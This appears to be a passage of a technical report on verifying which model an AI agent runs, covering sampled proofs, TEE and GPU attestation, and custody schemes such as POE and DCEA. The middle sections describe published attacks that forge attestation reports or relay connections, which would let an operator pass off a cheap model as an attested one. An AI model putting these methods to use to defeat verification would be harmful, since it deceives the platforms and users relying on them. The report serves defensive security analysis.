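A platform that can obtain a copy of the model can recompute the answer instead. In TOPLOC, one such method, the vendor records a compact summary of the model's internal values along with the answer. The checker runs the same text through its own copy and compares the resulting values with the summary, allowing for small rounding differences. This avoids the computation needed to produce a proof, but *TensorCommitments* (2026) notes that the checker needs the weights and a processor with enough memory to run the model. Song adds that customers of closed models don't have the weights and usually can't see the full prompt. The method is more practical for a platform that admits agents running on a few open-weight models and can afford to run those models itself.

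Other schemes prove only a random sample of the computation. In Song's FlashProve-Next, the vendor serves the model in its normal floating-point form and commits to a record of the intermediate values. The vendor must then prove randomly selected parts of the record, each of which may differ from the exact result by a permitted rounding error.

If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, the chance that k samples include at least one wrong part is 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. With ten samples, that chance is 99.9% when half the work is wrong, as might happen if the vendor used another model throughout, but less than 10% when 1% is wrong.

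A dishonest vendor can also prepare proofs in private and discard them until the sample misses the incorrect parts. Song requires 105 samples for each of three kinds of check, or 315 in total, to keep the vendor's chance of success below one in a trillion even after 2⁶⁴ attempts. This limit holds only if at least half of the work or half of the tokens are wrong. Lowering that threshold to a tenth raises the total to 2,073 samples, and the resources needed rise roughly in proportion.

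At the default setting, the vendor could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. Song accepts this because the common ways to save money, such as routing a request to a cheaper model, affect the whole response. That is reasonable for a customer worried about being overcharged, but less satisfactory for a platform, since changing one word in a post can reverse its meaning.

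These savings are also mostly theoretical for large models. Song's full sampled proof of a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. The test on a 30-billion-parameter model proved only one part of the scheme, with the weights public.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies sampling to models with up to 70 billion parameters. The vendor runs the model a second time, in a whole-number version, and the proofs cover this second run. They are not evidence that the original run took place, which might matter to a customer who paid for it. This matters less to a platform if the second run reproduces the posted text exactly, because the platform wants to know whether the text is the model's answer to the prompt.

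## Hardware attestation of a running model

Proving with cryptography that a model produced an answer takes tens of times as much computation as producing the answer. With hardware attestation, the machine runs the model normally, and the processor signs a statement about the software it loaded. This should take far less computation than a cryptographic proof, but the platform has to trust the company that made the processor.

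Hardware attestation depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from whoever controls the machine. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a shared physical one. The cloud company's staff can switch off the virtual machine, but they shouldn't be able to read its memory or alter its software. Most customers buy this protection to keep their data private, but a platform that wants to identify an agent needs a related feature, remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a report on the software inside the TEE.

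### From a nonce to a signed report

Suppose Acme Ltd runs its agent inside a TEE, and a forum wants to check the software. The exchange goes as follows:

1. While the machine starts up, the hardware hashes the first software it loads, and each piece of software then hashes the next before starting it. The processor keeps these hashes, known as measurements, in special registers.
2. The forum sends a nonce.
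3. Software in the TEE generates a new pair of keys. It puts the nonce and a hash of the public key in a blank field of the report.
4. The hardware adds the measurements and signs the report.
5. The forum checks that a chain of certificates connects the signature to the manufacturer, that the nonce is its own, that the measurements match the expected values, and that the processor has the latest security patches.
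6. The forum and the agent use the new key for the rest of their exchange.

Software can add to a register but can't overwrite it, because each new value depends on the old one. In a simplified version, the processor multiplies the old value by 10 and adds the new software's number. Loading software 3 and then software 5 gives 35, while the reverse order gives 53. Real processors use a hash instead, so nobody can feasibly find other software that would produce the expected value.

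The report includes the key to prevent a relay. Without it, Acme could pass the forum's nonce to another machine that runs the expected software and return that machine's report as its own. *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026) describes how the visitor compares the key in the report with the key that secures the connection. If the two keys match, the visitor is connected to the machine that produced the report.

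This holds only while the private key stays inside the TEE. Google Cloud is previewing a design for AMD machines that keeps the key in a more privileged layer, where even the virtual machine's operating system can't copy it. The software can still request signatures from that layer. Kolga and Albers acknowledge that anyone who takes over the software can therefore misuse the key without copying it.

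### Adding the graphics processor

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which the main processor's attestation report doesn't cover. The H100 was NVIDIA's first GPU with a protected mode and its own attestation reports. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues used patents, NVIDIA's published code and experiments to piece together how these features work.

NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture. When the chip starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive another key, which it uses to sign its reports. A report contains up to 64 measurements. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for the same driver and firmware versions, compares them with the report, and checks with NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates.

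The attestation report is useful even though the chip already refuses firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed. Signed firmware can be an old version with known flaws, and whoever controls the host machine can change the chip's security settings. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, a 2025 paper by Gu, Stephen and colleagues, gives both as reasons for attestation.

A report from the GPU is not enough without one from the main processor. The GPU receives its data and instructions from a driver in the virtual machine, and its report doesn't cover the driver's integrity, so the main processor's measurements must. The driver and the GPU also agree on keys to encrypt what passes between them, because the connection runs through parts of the machine that the host controls.

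One of two common ways to connect the reports is to use the same nonce in both. skills.cat's *near ai cloud* describes this method in its copy of instructions from NEAR AI, which sells access to models that run in TEEs. The shared nonce shows that both reports are fresh, but not that the two chips are in the same machine. To establish that, the platform relies on the measured software to request the report from the GPU it is actually using.

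The other way is to use a combined token. Intel offers a service that checks the main processor's report, sends the GPU's report to NVIDIA and puts both results in one signed token, which can cover up to eight GPUs (Intel, 2026). The platform then has only one signature to verify. But if NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no token, and the platform has to decide how to treat an agent that temporarily has no proof.

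### A worked example on Google Cloud

The security firm CENSUS tested Intel TDX and H100 chips together on Google Cloud in April 2025, when Google offered the combination only to invited customers. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes how the client sent a nonce and the virtual machine generated a key and a certificate for that key. Because a TDX machine can't sign a report that outsiders can check, it passed its measurements to a separate Intel program on the same computer, which signed them with a key that Intel certifies. The client checked the result, connected using the new certificate and requested the GPU's report over that connection. CENSUS had to link the two reports through the connection because Intel's combined token did not yet work on Google Cloud.

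| Field | What it shows | What CENSUS found |
|---|---|---|
| MRSEAM | Which version of Intel's TDX software protects the machine | No way to rebuild the software and compare |
| MRTD | Which firmware started the virtual machine | Matched using a Google tool, but the source code is secret |
| RTMR0 | Settings and events during startup | Hard to predict, and not attempted |
| RTMR1 | Which operating system kernel the machine loaded | Matched exactly |
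| RTMR2 and RTMR3 | Software recorded later, if any | Both zero in this setup |
| REPORTDATA | That the report answers this nonce and belongs to this certificate | Worked as intended |
| GPU token | That the H100's firmware matches NVIDIA's reference values | Worked, but doesn't cover the driver |

None of these fields identifies a model. The client in this test uploaded its own program and data after the checks, so its operator already knew what would run. A forum's operators would not see that upload. The report could support the claim about which model is running only if the measured software included the model's weights or recorded their hash in a register before loading them.

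The patch level needs its own check. Intel publishes a sample token, issued in June 2026, in which every GPU passes and Intel's signature is valid. But the token also lists the processor's patch status as "OutOfDate", with a patch level from May 2025 and six applicable security advisories. A forum that checked only the signature would accept this machine. Whether to accept it depends on the vulnerabilities described in the advisories, and Intel leaves that decision to whoever receives the token.

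The forum must also trust Intel not to sign false reports. CENSUS notes that Intel can derive the private keys that certify each processor's reports, so it could produce a false report that passed every check. CENSUS considers this unlikely. If the forum relies on Intel's token instead of the original report, it must also trust the token service. CENSUS found a bug in that service during its tests, and advises clients to compare the token with the report.

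### Published measurements and reproducible builds

The sample token's RTMR1 value begins 70c3be9f. A forum can interpret this value only if someone has published a list showing which software produces it. The forum also needs a reason to believe the list, because a publisher could describe one program and give the hash of another.

A reproducible build lets anyone check that a program's hash matches its source code. The publisher releases the source code and exact build instructions, and anyone who follows them gets a file that is identical byte for byte and so has the same hash. Ordinary builds often differ slightly because of a timestamp or a newer version of some tool. CENSUS rebuilt the Intel program that signs TDX reports, using fixed versions of the operating system and tools, and got the published measurement. It also found that one build script could reuse an older environment left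 on the machine, which might change the result.

Other parts of the system remain closed. CENSUS could not rebuild Intel's TDX software, and Google had not published the source of its firmware. According to Gu and colleagues, most of the GPU's protected mode is also closed. A match with NVIDIA's reference values therefore shows that the chip runs what NVIDIA released, but outsiders can't inspect what that code does.

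A report can also contain information that looks like a measurement but isn't one. Phala, another company that runs models in TEEs, includes the address of its source code in its reports. According to its documentation, the address is only a label unless a measurement supports it.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, publishes the expected measurements for its encrypted service as signed releases in a public repository. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* says the code is open source and builds reproducibly. But when the service launched in September, Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere was still planning to open-source the full serving stack.

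Someone also has to read the code, and every update changes the measurement. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, reviewed dozens of versions of NEAR AI's software between July and November. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind NEAR AI, Phala and the reseller Venice, and it covered a shared component. A matching measurement shows that a machine is running the published code, but often few people have examined that code.

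If Acme keeps its agent's code secret, the forum can't interpret the measurement, but it can record the value and notice when it changes. The value would change if an operator replaced a measured model between March and April, but the forum couldn't distinguish this from a routine update.

### What a report shows about an agent's account

Attestation provides the strongest evidence when an operator runs an open-weight model and the agent's program in one TEE. If the measurements cover the model, the program and the agent's starting instructions, and the forum accepts only posts signed with the key in the attestation report, then a sound report is strong evidence for the model claim and for the configuration claim as of startup. It is also good evidence that software produced each post, provided the measured program gives people no way to insert text directly.

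The attestation report identifies a type of processor and the software on it, but not who operates the agent. The same software gives the same measurements whoever rents the machine, so a forum that wants to know who Acme is still needs a credential from someone who has checked.

The measurements also leave out whatever reaches the agent after startup. An attested agent that fetched its instructions from a web page, as Moltbook's agents did, would have the same measurements whatever the page contained. If its owner sent it a particular sentence to post, the agent would post it with a valid signature.

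Most agents call a model at a remote vendor. If Acme's agent does, Acme's report can show that its program sends each thread to the vendor's address and posts the answer unchanged, but it can't show which model the vendor runs. If the vendor's servers are also attested, Acme's program could check the servers' attestation report before sending anything, and the forum would rely on Acme's measured program to make that check.

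If only the vendor is attested, the evidence goes to Acme, which can still post whatever it likes. NEAR AI signs each response with a key that its hardware report covers, and Acme could forward that signature to the forum. A response signed this way has the same gaps as any other signed response. Phala warns that a valid hardware report doesn't by itself verify a particular response, so the forum needs both the report and the signature.

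An early IETF draft from July, *AIR v1* (2026), proposes a standard format for a portable receipt that would accompany each answer and carry the machine's measurements. It doesn't attempt to prove that the model is correct, and a single receipt can't combine the separate main processor and GPU reports that large models need.

### Designs that only compare declarations

Some designs use the word "attestation" for a much weaker check. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes a system for agents that send requests to other organisations. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents, and a checkpoint outside the model examines every request. Before an agent runs, the checkpoint compares the agent's model, its web search tool and a hash of its instructions with an approved list.

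Nguyen and Husain tested this in a simulation. Every attempt to swap an agent's model succeeded without the comparison, and none succeeded with it. But the whole simulation runs in one process and has no signed reports. Nguyen and Husain explain that a signature would add nothing there, because no untrusted party supplies the measurements. The result shows that the checkpoint blocks an agent when it has accurate information about a mismatch, but a platform would have difficulty getting that information from an operator who may be lying.

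The simulation also checks the agent on the side that receives a request. Nguyen and Husain have separately released software that lets an organisation check a visiting agent using a signed report from the visitor's own machine. They acknowledge that a compromised machine could sign a false report, and they have not implemented hardware attestation. Their test results come from the simulation, not this software.

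The design could still help a cooperative operator. If an employee at Acme replaced the approved model without permission, but the machine still reported accurately which model it was running, other organisations would refuse the agent's requests. The design is also fast, taking about 174 microseconds per request, nearly all of it spent verifying signatures and keeping a log. Comparing the model and tool takes 0.2 microseconds. These figures don't measure the time hardware attestation would take.

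### Services and overhead in 2026

Several companies sold attested inference in 2026, mainly to keep customers' data private. Cohere's service, launched on September 16, runs on Intel or AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs. Cohere lists Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen among the open models it supports. NEAR AI runs models under Intel TDX and gives customers a token signed by Intel, so they don't have to rely on NEAR AI's own checks. An open-source tool, *private ai verifier*, can check reports from NEAR AI and two smaller services, Tinfoil and RedPill.

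| Service | Status | Evidence for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Model Vault (encrypted) | Launched in September 2026 | A check before each session and a certificate with every response |
| NEAR AI Cloud | On sale | A token signed by Intel, and signed responses |
| Phala | On sale | A hardware report tied to the service's keys |
| Tinfoil | On sale | A hardware report that an independent tool can check |
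| OpenAI Private Inference | Testing with a few customers since November 2026 | Attested environments, according to OpenAI |

These services still handle a small share of the traffic. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many model providers, processes about 25 trillion tokens a day, and Miller estimates that providers using TEEs handle at most 0.5% of them, or about 125 billion.

OpenAI's test could matter more to platforms, since many agents depend on closed models like OpenAI's. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that the aim is to process customers' data without OpenAI being able to read it. An attestation report could support this without identifying the model, because customers worried about privacy need to know what the serving software does with their prompts, not which weights it loads. A platform would need a report that also covered the weights,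 and a published value to compare them with.

The protection should slow a model down only slightly. The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory while it works, according to Gu and colleagues, so its calculations can run as usual. The extra work comes mostly from encrypting data moving between the main processor and the GPU. If the model's weights fit in the GPU's memory, they are transferred once, and each request then moves relatively little data. Tasks that constantly move large amounts of data would slow down more.

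*Private ML SDK*, a toolkit for running models in TEEs, advertises "up to 99% efficiency" compared with ordinary operation. This is the vendor's best case, not an independent measurement. Cohere charged nothing extra for its encrypted service at launch, perhaps because the overhead was small or because it chose to absorb the cost. Even if the true slowdown were 20%, attestation would add far less overhead than a cryptographic proof.

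## Known breaks of hardware attestation

An attestation report is reliable only if the processor alone can sign it, the software keeps running as measured, and the report comes from the machine at the other end of the connection. Since autumn 2025, researchers have shown that each condition can fail. The table groups the attacks by the access an attacker needs. DDR4 and DDR5 are the previous and current generations of server memory, and the BIOS is the software that starts a machine.

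| Attack | Made public | Hardware | Access needed | Equipment | Result | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 2025 | Intel servers with DDR4 | Physical | — | Attestation key extracted | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | Physical | About $50 | Protected memory exposed | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | Physical, plus the operating system | Under $1,000 | False reports, on Intel | Out of scope |
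| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | Brief physical access, plus the host's software | $159 in parts | False reports, on Intel TDX | Both companies told before publication |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | AMD Zen processors | The host's software | None | Isolation broken | — |
| Fabricked | 2026 | AMD EPYC processors | The host's software | None | Isolation broken | Firmware released in November and December 2025 |
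| BreakFAST | May 2026 | AMD Zen 4 and Zen 5 | The host's software | None | False reports | Accepted as a flaw, firmware through server makers |
| Mior | November 2026 | AMD Zen 5 | The host's software and BIOS | A graphics card or similar device | False reports | Firmware in August, more planned for December |
| Attested TLS flaw | March 2026 | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP | The network, plus a leaked key | None | Genuine reports from the wrong machine | Some products changed, others still vulnerable in September |

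### Physical access to memory

WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop each require someone to put a small device between a memory module and its slot. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says that, among Intel's servers, WireTap and Battering RAM applied only to third-generation Xeon machines, which use DDR4. Battering RAM also worked on AMD servers with DDR4. *Mind the Gap*, by Flashbots, which runs TEE-protected services for Ethereum traders, lists WireTap among the attacks that extracted the keys Intel machines use to sign attestation reports. Battering RAM exposes protected memory. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that Intel machines keep the signing keys in memory, so an attacker who can read it can also forge reports.

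*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company, extended this kind of attack to DDR5. The team's equipment cost under $1,000 in second-hand parts, compared with around $170,000 in earlier estimates, and they consider the attack within reach of hobbyists. The attacker must also control the machine's operating system. The attack takes three minutes, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

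Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a fully updated Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", which a careful forum would require. With that key, they could sign a report describing any software they chose, on any computer, without using a TEE. The report would pass all of a forum's usual checks, because its certificates would lead to Intel, its nonce would be fresh, and its measurements and patch level would match the expected values.

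For a platform that wants to know which model an agent runs, the most important result is an attack on NVIDIA's GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues ran two applications, one a chat interface for a language model, without hardware protection, and both passed attestation using a genuine GPU report from a different computer. The attack worked because only the measured software ties a GPU report to a particular machine, and the main processor's report of that software was false. An operator who can do this could present evidence of a large model in a TEE while running a small one on an ordinary machine.

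The team achieved less against AMD's newest server processors. It extracted a program's own signing key from inside a protected virtual machine, but did not say it had forged an attestation report. This is still serious for a platform, because a key held inside the virtual machine links an agent's connection to its report.

The weakness exists because Intel adopted a simpler form of memory encryption, with fewer guarantees, to cover up to 1 TB on servers. Its earlier TEE for PCs had stronger encryption but covered only up to 512 MB. Intel has indicated that an update can't change the encryption on existing processors, and Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Sakurai adds that Intel discontinued the PC version partly because it was slow, and considers it unrealistic as of 2026 to wait for a robust hardware fix.

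DDRop made physical attacks cheaper and harder to notice. The parts cost $159, not counting development and assembly, and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports that someone can install the device in minutes. TEE.fail's equipment had to slow the memory down, but DDRop runs at full speed. After one brief visit to install the device, an attacker who controls the host's software can do everything else remotely.

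The DDRop team got Intel's trusted software to issue a valid report in which a virtual machine under the attacker's control had the measurement of a trusted one, without extracting a signing key. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), some of the results, such as reading another customer's memory, worked only in TDX's default mode. The false report also worked in the stricter optional mode, so a platform couldn't protect itself by requiring that mode. DDRop also interferes with protected virtual machines on AMD processors, but the team demonstrated false reports only on TDX.

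### Control of the host's software

An operator who can't physically open the server may still control its hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines. AMD designed SEV-SNP to protect virtual machines from a malicious hypervisor, so AMD can't dismiss attacks from the hypervisor as out of scope.

Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues showed in *StackWarp* that a hypervisor could interfere with how programs run inside a protected virtual machine. A group at ETH Zurich developed Fabricked, BreakFAST and Mior, which it presents on a website called XCA, short for interconnect corruption attacks. AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips joined by an interconnect, and the group argues that performance and security place conflicting demands on the interconnect's design.

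Fabricked broke the isolation between the hypervisor and the virtual machine. Such a break can mislead a platform even if nobody forges a report. Suppose Acme's machine correctly reports that it has loaded model M and a program that posts M's answers unchanged. If Acme's hypervisor can later write to the protected memory, Acme can alter the program, and measurements taken at startup will not show the change.

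BreakFAST and Mior both produced false reports. According to XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026), the attack needed no physical access and no knowledge of the targeted virtual machine, and every attempt succeeded. XCA confirmed the attack on a Zen 4 and a Zen 5 processor, and also used BreakFAST to turn on debugging in a virtual machine that was supposed to forbid it.

Mior required control of the BIOS and the hypervisor, plus a device such as a graphics card. The group argues this is a fair test, since AMD tells customers not to trust the BIOS either. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the group read and changed protected memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, a malicious virtual machine produced attestation reports that described a harmless one. The group tested a single Zen 5 processor and thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also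 be vulnerable. Skyfall, an attack made public the same week, reads secrets from protected virtual machines but can't change their memory or forge reports.

All of these software attacks were on AMD processors, but that doesn't show that Intel's are safer. XCA calls it an open question whether Intel and Arm processors have flaws like the one behind BreakFAST, because researchers have not fully studied the corresponding parts of those processors.

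#### Patches in December 2026

AMD's fixes take time to reach a server. AMD sends new firmware to server makers, each maker prepares a BIOS update, and the server's owner has to install it. For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists firmware released to server makers between November 26 and December 15, 2025. AMD acknowledged BreakFAST as a flaw within its threat model. In its May bulletin, AMD (2026) directs customers to their server maker for the updates.

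The fix for Mior is the least complete. AMD has listed firmware for the processor's security component since August 12, but it planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in December, a month after the attack became public. Many servers therefore probably still lack the full fix.

A dishonest operator has no reason to install an update that stops it from cheating, but the platform can require the update because the attestation report includes the patch level. For Fabricked, AMD publishes the minimum patch level for each type of processor, which is 5 for the EPYC 9005 series. AMD also derives the key that signs the report partly from the patch level, which should prevent a machine on old firmware from passing as an updated one.

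This check can't help before a fix exists. The ETH Zurich group told AMD about BreakFAST on September 26, 2025 and published it on May 12, 2026. For at least part of those seven and a half months, a fully updated machine could have produced a false report, and the platform could not have known that the method existed.

### A genuine report from the wrong machine

An attacker can exploit the attested TLS flaw even with a genuine report. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most connections on the web, begins each connection with a handshake in which the two sides agree on keys. In one form of attested TLS, the server produces its attestation report during the handshake so the client can check the server's software before sending it anything.

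In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) examined seven ways of tying the report to the connection. Using ProVerif, a program that analyses security protocols mathematically, they found that all seven allowed a relay. A client could accept a genuine report from one machine while its connection led to another.

The attacker needs a private key as well as a position on the network. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), explains that the report attests to a short-lived private key, and that an attacker who obtains this key can relay or divert the connection. The attack fails if the key never leaves the TEE. But keys do leak, through bugs, poor random numbers or breaks of isolation, and the report would remain valid after a leak.

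One of the seven methods combined a fresh nonce with the server's public key, the same two items the forum relied on in its exchange with Acme. Affected products that used this combination included Cocos AI, a system for running AI models in TEEs, and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) also names Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp.

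Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the report after the handshake. By then, the two sides share the key that will encrypt their messages, so the machine can tie its report to that key. In July, a group project of the Confidential Computing Consortium archived its vulnerable code, and the developers of one proposed standard withdrew their proposal the next day. Privasys, another affected company, switched to sending the report after the handshake in September. That month, Sardar and colleagues still considered Meta's system and Contrast vulnerable.

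*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) argues that the fault lies in the protocol, not in the hardware or in remote attestation itself, as some headlines had suggested. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells software for TEEs. The attestation report is genuine, but the machine has to produce it before the key that encrypts the messages exists, so nothing ties the report to that key. Anjuna instead checks each machine first and, only if it passes, gives it a secret that it needs to open the connection.

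Van Lare is right about this flaw, and the research supports the distinction. Sardar and colleagues assumed that the hardware was sound, and their remedy keeps the hardware and changes the order of events. But Van Lare also claims that TEEs from Intel and AMD still work as intended. BreakFAST had already disproved this for some AMD machines, and TEE.fail had done so for machines that an attacker can physically access. Anjuna's method also depends on the report being true, because a machine with a forged report would pass the check and receive the secret.

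The analysis covers a client checking a server. For an agent, the closest case is Acme's program checking a model vendor's servers before sending them a thread. If someone diverted that connection, the answers might come from a different model on an unprotected machine, even if Acme were honest and its own report accurate. Sardar and colleagues also caution that even a successful attestation does not show that an AI agent remains under effective control.

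### What the chip makers promise

Intel responded to TEE.fail by saying that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no fix. AMD has released firmware against at least one other physical attack. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists this December 2025 firmware as an extra precaution, while maintaining that the attack was outside AMD's threat model.

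The threat model also affects which problems appear in public databases. In Sardar and colleagues' comparison, WireTap and TEE.fail have no entry in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities. BreakFAST and Fabricked have entries with severity scores of up to 5.9 out of 10, and the attested TLS flaw scores 7.5. A platform that refused every machine with an unpatched vulnerability from the catalogue would still accept a machine vulnerable to TEE.fail.

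The chip makers' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer. Suppose a hospital rents a protected virtual machine from Google to analyse patient records. It mainly wants protection from other customers, intruders and careless or dishonest staff. Google restricts access to its data centres and has a lot to lose from an attack on its customers. If something goes wrong, the hospital can sue Google under its contract.

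Some risk remains because DDRop needs only one short visit to the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several ways someone might get physical access, such as through technicians who already have it, by tampering during delivery, or through orders from the authorities. The hospital can reduce the risk by choosing a provider it trusts.

A forum that wants to verify Acme's agent is in a different position, because Acme is the party under suspicion and may also own the server. Its staff could open the machine in their own office and take as long as they like. They also control the hypervisor and the BIOS. The forum has no contract with Acme's data centre and may not know whether the server is in one. An attestation report certifies the processor model, its patch level and the software at startup, but not the processor's location (Rezabek, 2026).

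The value of a report therefore depends heavily on who has custody of the machine:

| Where the agent runs | What the operator controls | What the forum has to worry about |
|---|---|---|
| A virtual machine in a large cloud | The software inside the virtual machine | Help from someone inside the cloud company |
| A whole server rented from a data centre | The host's software, and perhaps its BIOS | Software attacks such as BreakFAST |
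| The operator's own server | The software and the hardware | Both software and physical attacks |

The forum receives the same kind of report in each case. If it accepts a valid report from any genuine Intel processor, its security depends on the least protected one in the world. Many cryptocurrency networks already have this problem because they let any machine join if its report shows a trusted status. Chuang and colleagues tested TEE.fail against several such systems, including BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars a month in Ethereum transactions. They showed that a dishonest BuilderNet operator could extract secrets and profit from other people's trades without detection. A forum for agents has much less money at stake, but the operators of its agents can be just as anonymous.

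Whether an operator would go to this trouble depends on the reward. A spammer gains little from a false attestation report if the forum also admits agents without one. An operator who charges customers for an expensive model but secretly runs a cheap one saves money on every request and could soon recover the cost of a $159 device. The skill and server needed would cost far more than the device, though an operator running its own models may already have both.

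Physical attacks are less of a risk if the model runs on the servers of a company such as Cohere. Acme has no physical access to those servers, and Cohere has little reason to deceive the forum on behalf of one customer. The forum would still need to know that the report came from Cohere's machines rather than one in Acme's office.

### Approved processors and Proof of Cloud

Since existing servers can't be secured against their owners, most proposed remedies are meant to show who has custody of the machine. The simplest is a list of approved processors. Each processor has a unique identifier, which appears in the attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificate for the key that signed the report. A data-centre company can publish the identifiers of its machines, and a forum can reject reports from any others.

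Such a list is useful even against someone who has extracted a key. Suppose the list includes processor 4417, in a guarded data centre, but not processor 9052, in Acme's office. Acme can use the key from 9052 to sign a false report about any software, but Intel's certificate ties that key to 9052, so the forum will reject the report. For the same reason, an operator who has extracted one key can't use it to pass as 1,000 processors, so a limit of one account per processor would still work.

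AMD already offers something similar to cloud companies. It can issue a registered company a signing key, called a VLEK, and reports signed with that key show which company the machine belongs to. Sakurai notes that AMD's documentation doesn't appear to open this option to other organisations. Google and Microsoft also provide some evidence of where a virtual machine runs, but each uses its own format, so a forum would have to support them separately.

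Flashbots uses the name Proof of Cloud for any cryptographic proof that a protected program is running on hardware in a known data centre. An alliance of companies, most from the cryptocurrency industry, uses the same name for a public registry of processors and the facilities that house them. Its members include Flashbots, Phala and zkVerify. zkVerify (2025) explains that several members must check and sign each entry and that nobody can alter old entries. According to iExec's *Proof of Cloud*, members also inspect machines in person.

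This helps independent data centres, whose names would mean little to a forum. But the members are vouching for their own industry, and an inspection shows only where a machine was on the day of the visit. Requiring several signatures makes it harder for one dishonest member to add a machine, but it doesn't stop someone from moving it afterwards.

Flashbots and its research partners have also designed a more thorough check, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It combines the processor's report with one from a TPM (a separate security chip that records how the computer started) or a virtual TPM. The data-centre company certifies the TPM's key. The forum confirms that the two reports describe the same startup and refer to each other, which prevents an operator from pairing a report from its own machine with a TPM report from a guarded machine.

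On a rented physical server, DCEA can also show which hypervisor started, so a forum could reject one it didn't recognise. Flashbots has built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. Wider use depends on data-centre companies giving customers access to these chips, which not all do. AMD's reports also lack some of the fields DCEA compares. The extra TPM report takes about 300 milliseconds with a virtual TPM and 550 with a physical one, according to figures Sakurai cites. That delay would hardly matter if the forum checked an agent once an hour.

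### Intel's ownership endorsements

Intel has proposed a lighter method called Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). An endorsement is a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define its format. Suppose that Acme rents a server from a data-centre company called Norhall:

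1. Norhall reads the machine's identifier, 7731, and signs an endorsement stating that machine 7731 belongs to norhall.example.
2. Acme's agent sends the forum its attestation report, Intel's certificate and Norhall's endorsement.
3. The forum checks all the signatures and confirms that the endorsement is still in date.
4. It compares the identifier in Intel's certificate with the one in the endorsement. If both are 7731, the report came from a machine that Norhall claims as its own.

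If Acme attached Norhall's endorsement to a report from its own office, the identifiers would differ and the check would fail.

Intel doesn't decide who may sign endorsements. Acme could buy a server and truthfully endorse it as Acme's property, and the forum would learn from the endorsement that Acme had physical access. The forum therefore needs its own list of owners that it trusts to guard their machines. Bronk and colleagues recommend using a web domain as the owner's name and allow a legal entity identifier, so the forum could connect the endorsement to a company's public record.

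An endorsement can also become outdated. If Norhall sells machine 7731 without resetting it, the new owner can keep using the endorsement until it expires or Norhall withdraws it. Intel's software sets a default lifetime of five years, but Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. A thief who restarts a stolen server without resetting it could do the same as the new owner, and so could an outsider who colluded with the data centre's staff to remove a machine. Flashbots expects large cloud companies to monitor their inventories, but the forum has to trust that they do.

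POE also provides no information about the hypervisor. If Norhall rents out whole servers, Acme can install any hypervisor on machine 7731, and the endorsement remains valid. Software attacks therefore remain possible, which is why Flashbots regards POE as a minimum when the operator may be hostile.

Intel has already released part of the system, a tool that extracts machine identifiers. An Intel moderator, Benny_Intel, announced it in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*. Sakurai reported in September 2026 that Intel was shipping POE with its official attestation software. The format is still a draft by three Intel employees and covers only Intel processors. A forum can use it only for machines whose owners have signed endorsements.

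Sakurai's own proposal, TEE Anchor, applies the same idea to processors from Intel, AMD and Arm. Any organisation can sign certificates for its machines and cancel them without waiting for the chip maker. Sakurai's published prototype added about 5 milliseconds to each check on Intel machines. The Arm test used an emulator because no suitable Arm server was available. TEE Anchor assumes the organisation guards its machines properly, so the forum still has to decide which organisations to trust.

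| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud company | AMD | In use, for cloud companies only |
| Proof of Cloud registry | Several members of the alliance | Intel and AMD | Registry described by members in December 2025 |
| DCEA | The chip maker and the data-centre company | Intel TDX | Prototype on Google Cloud |
| POE | The owner or its representative | Intel | Software available, format still a draft |
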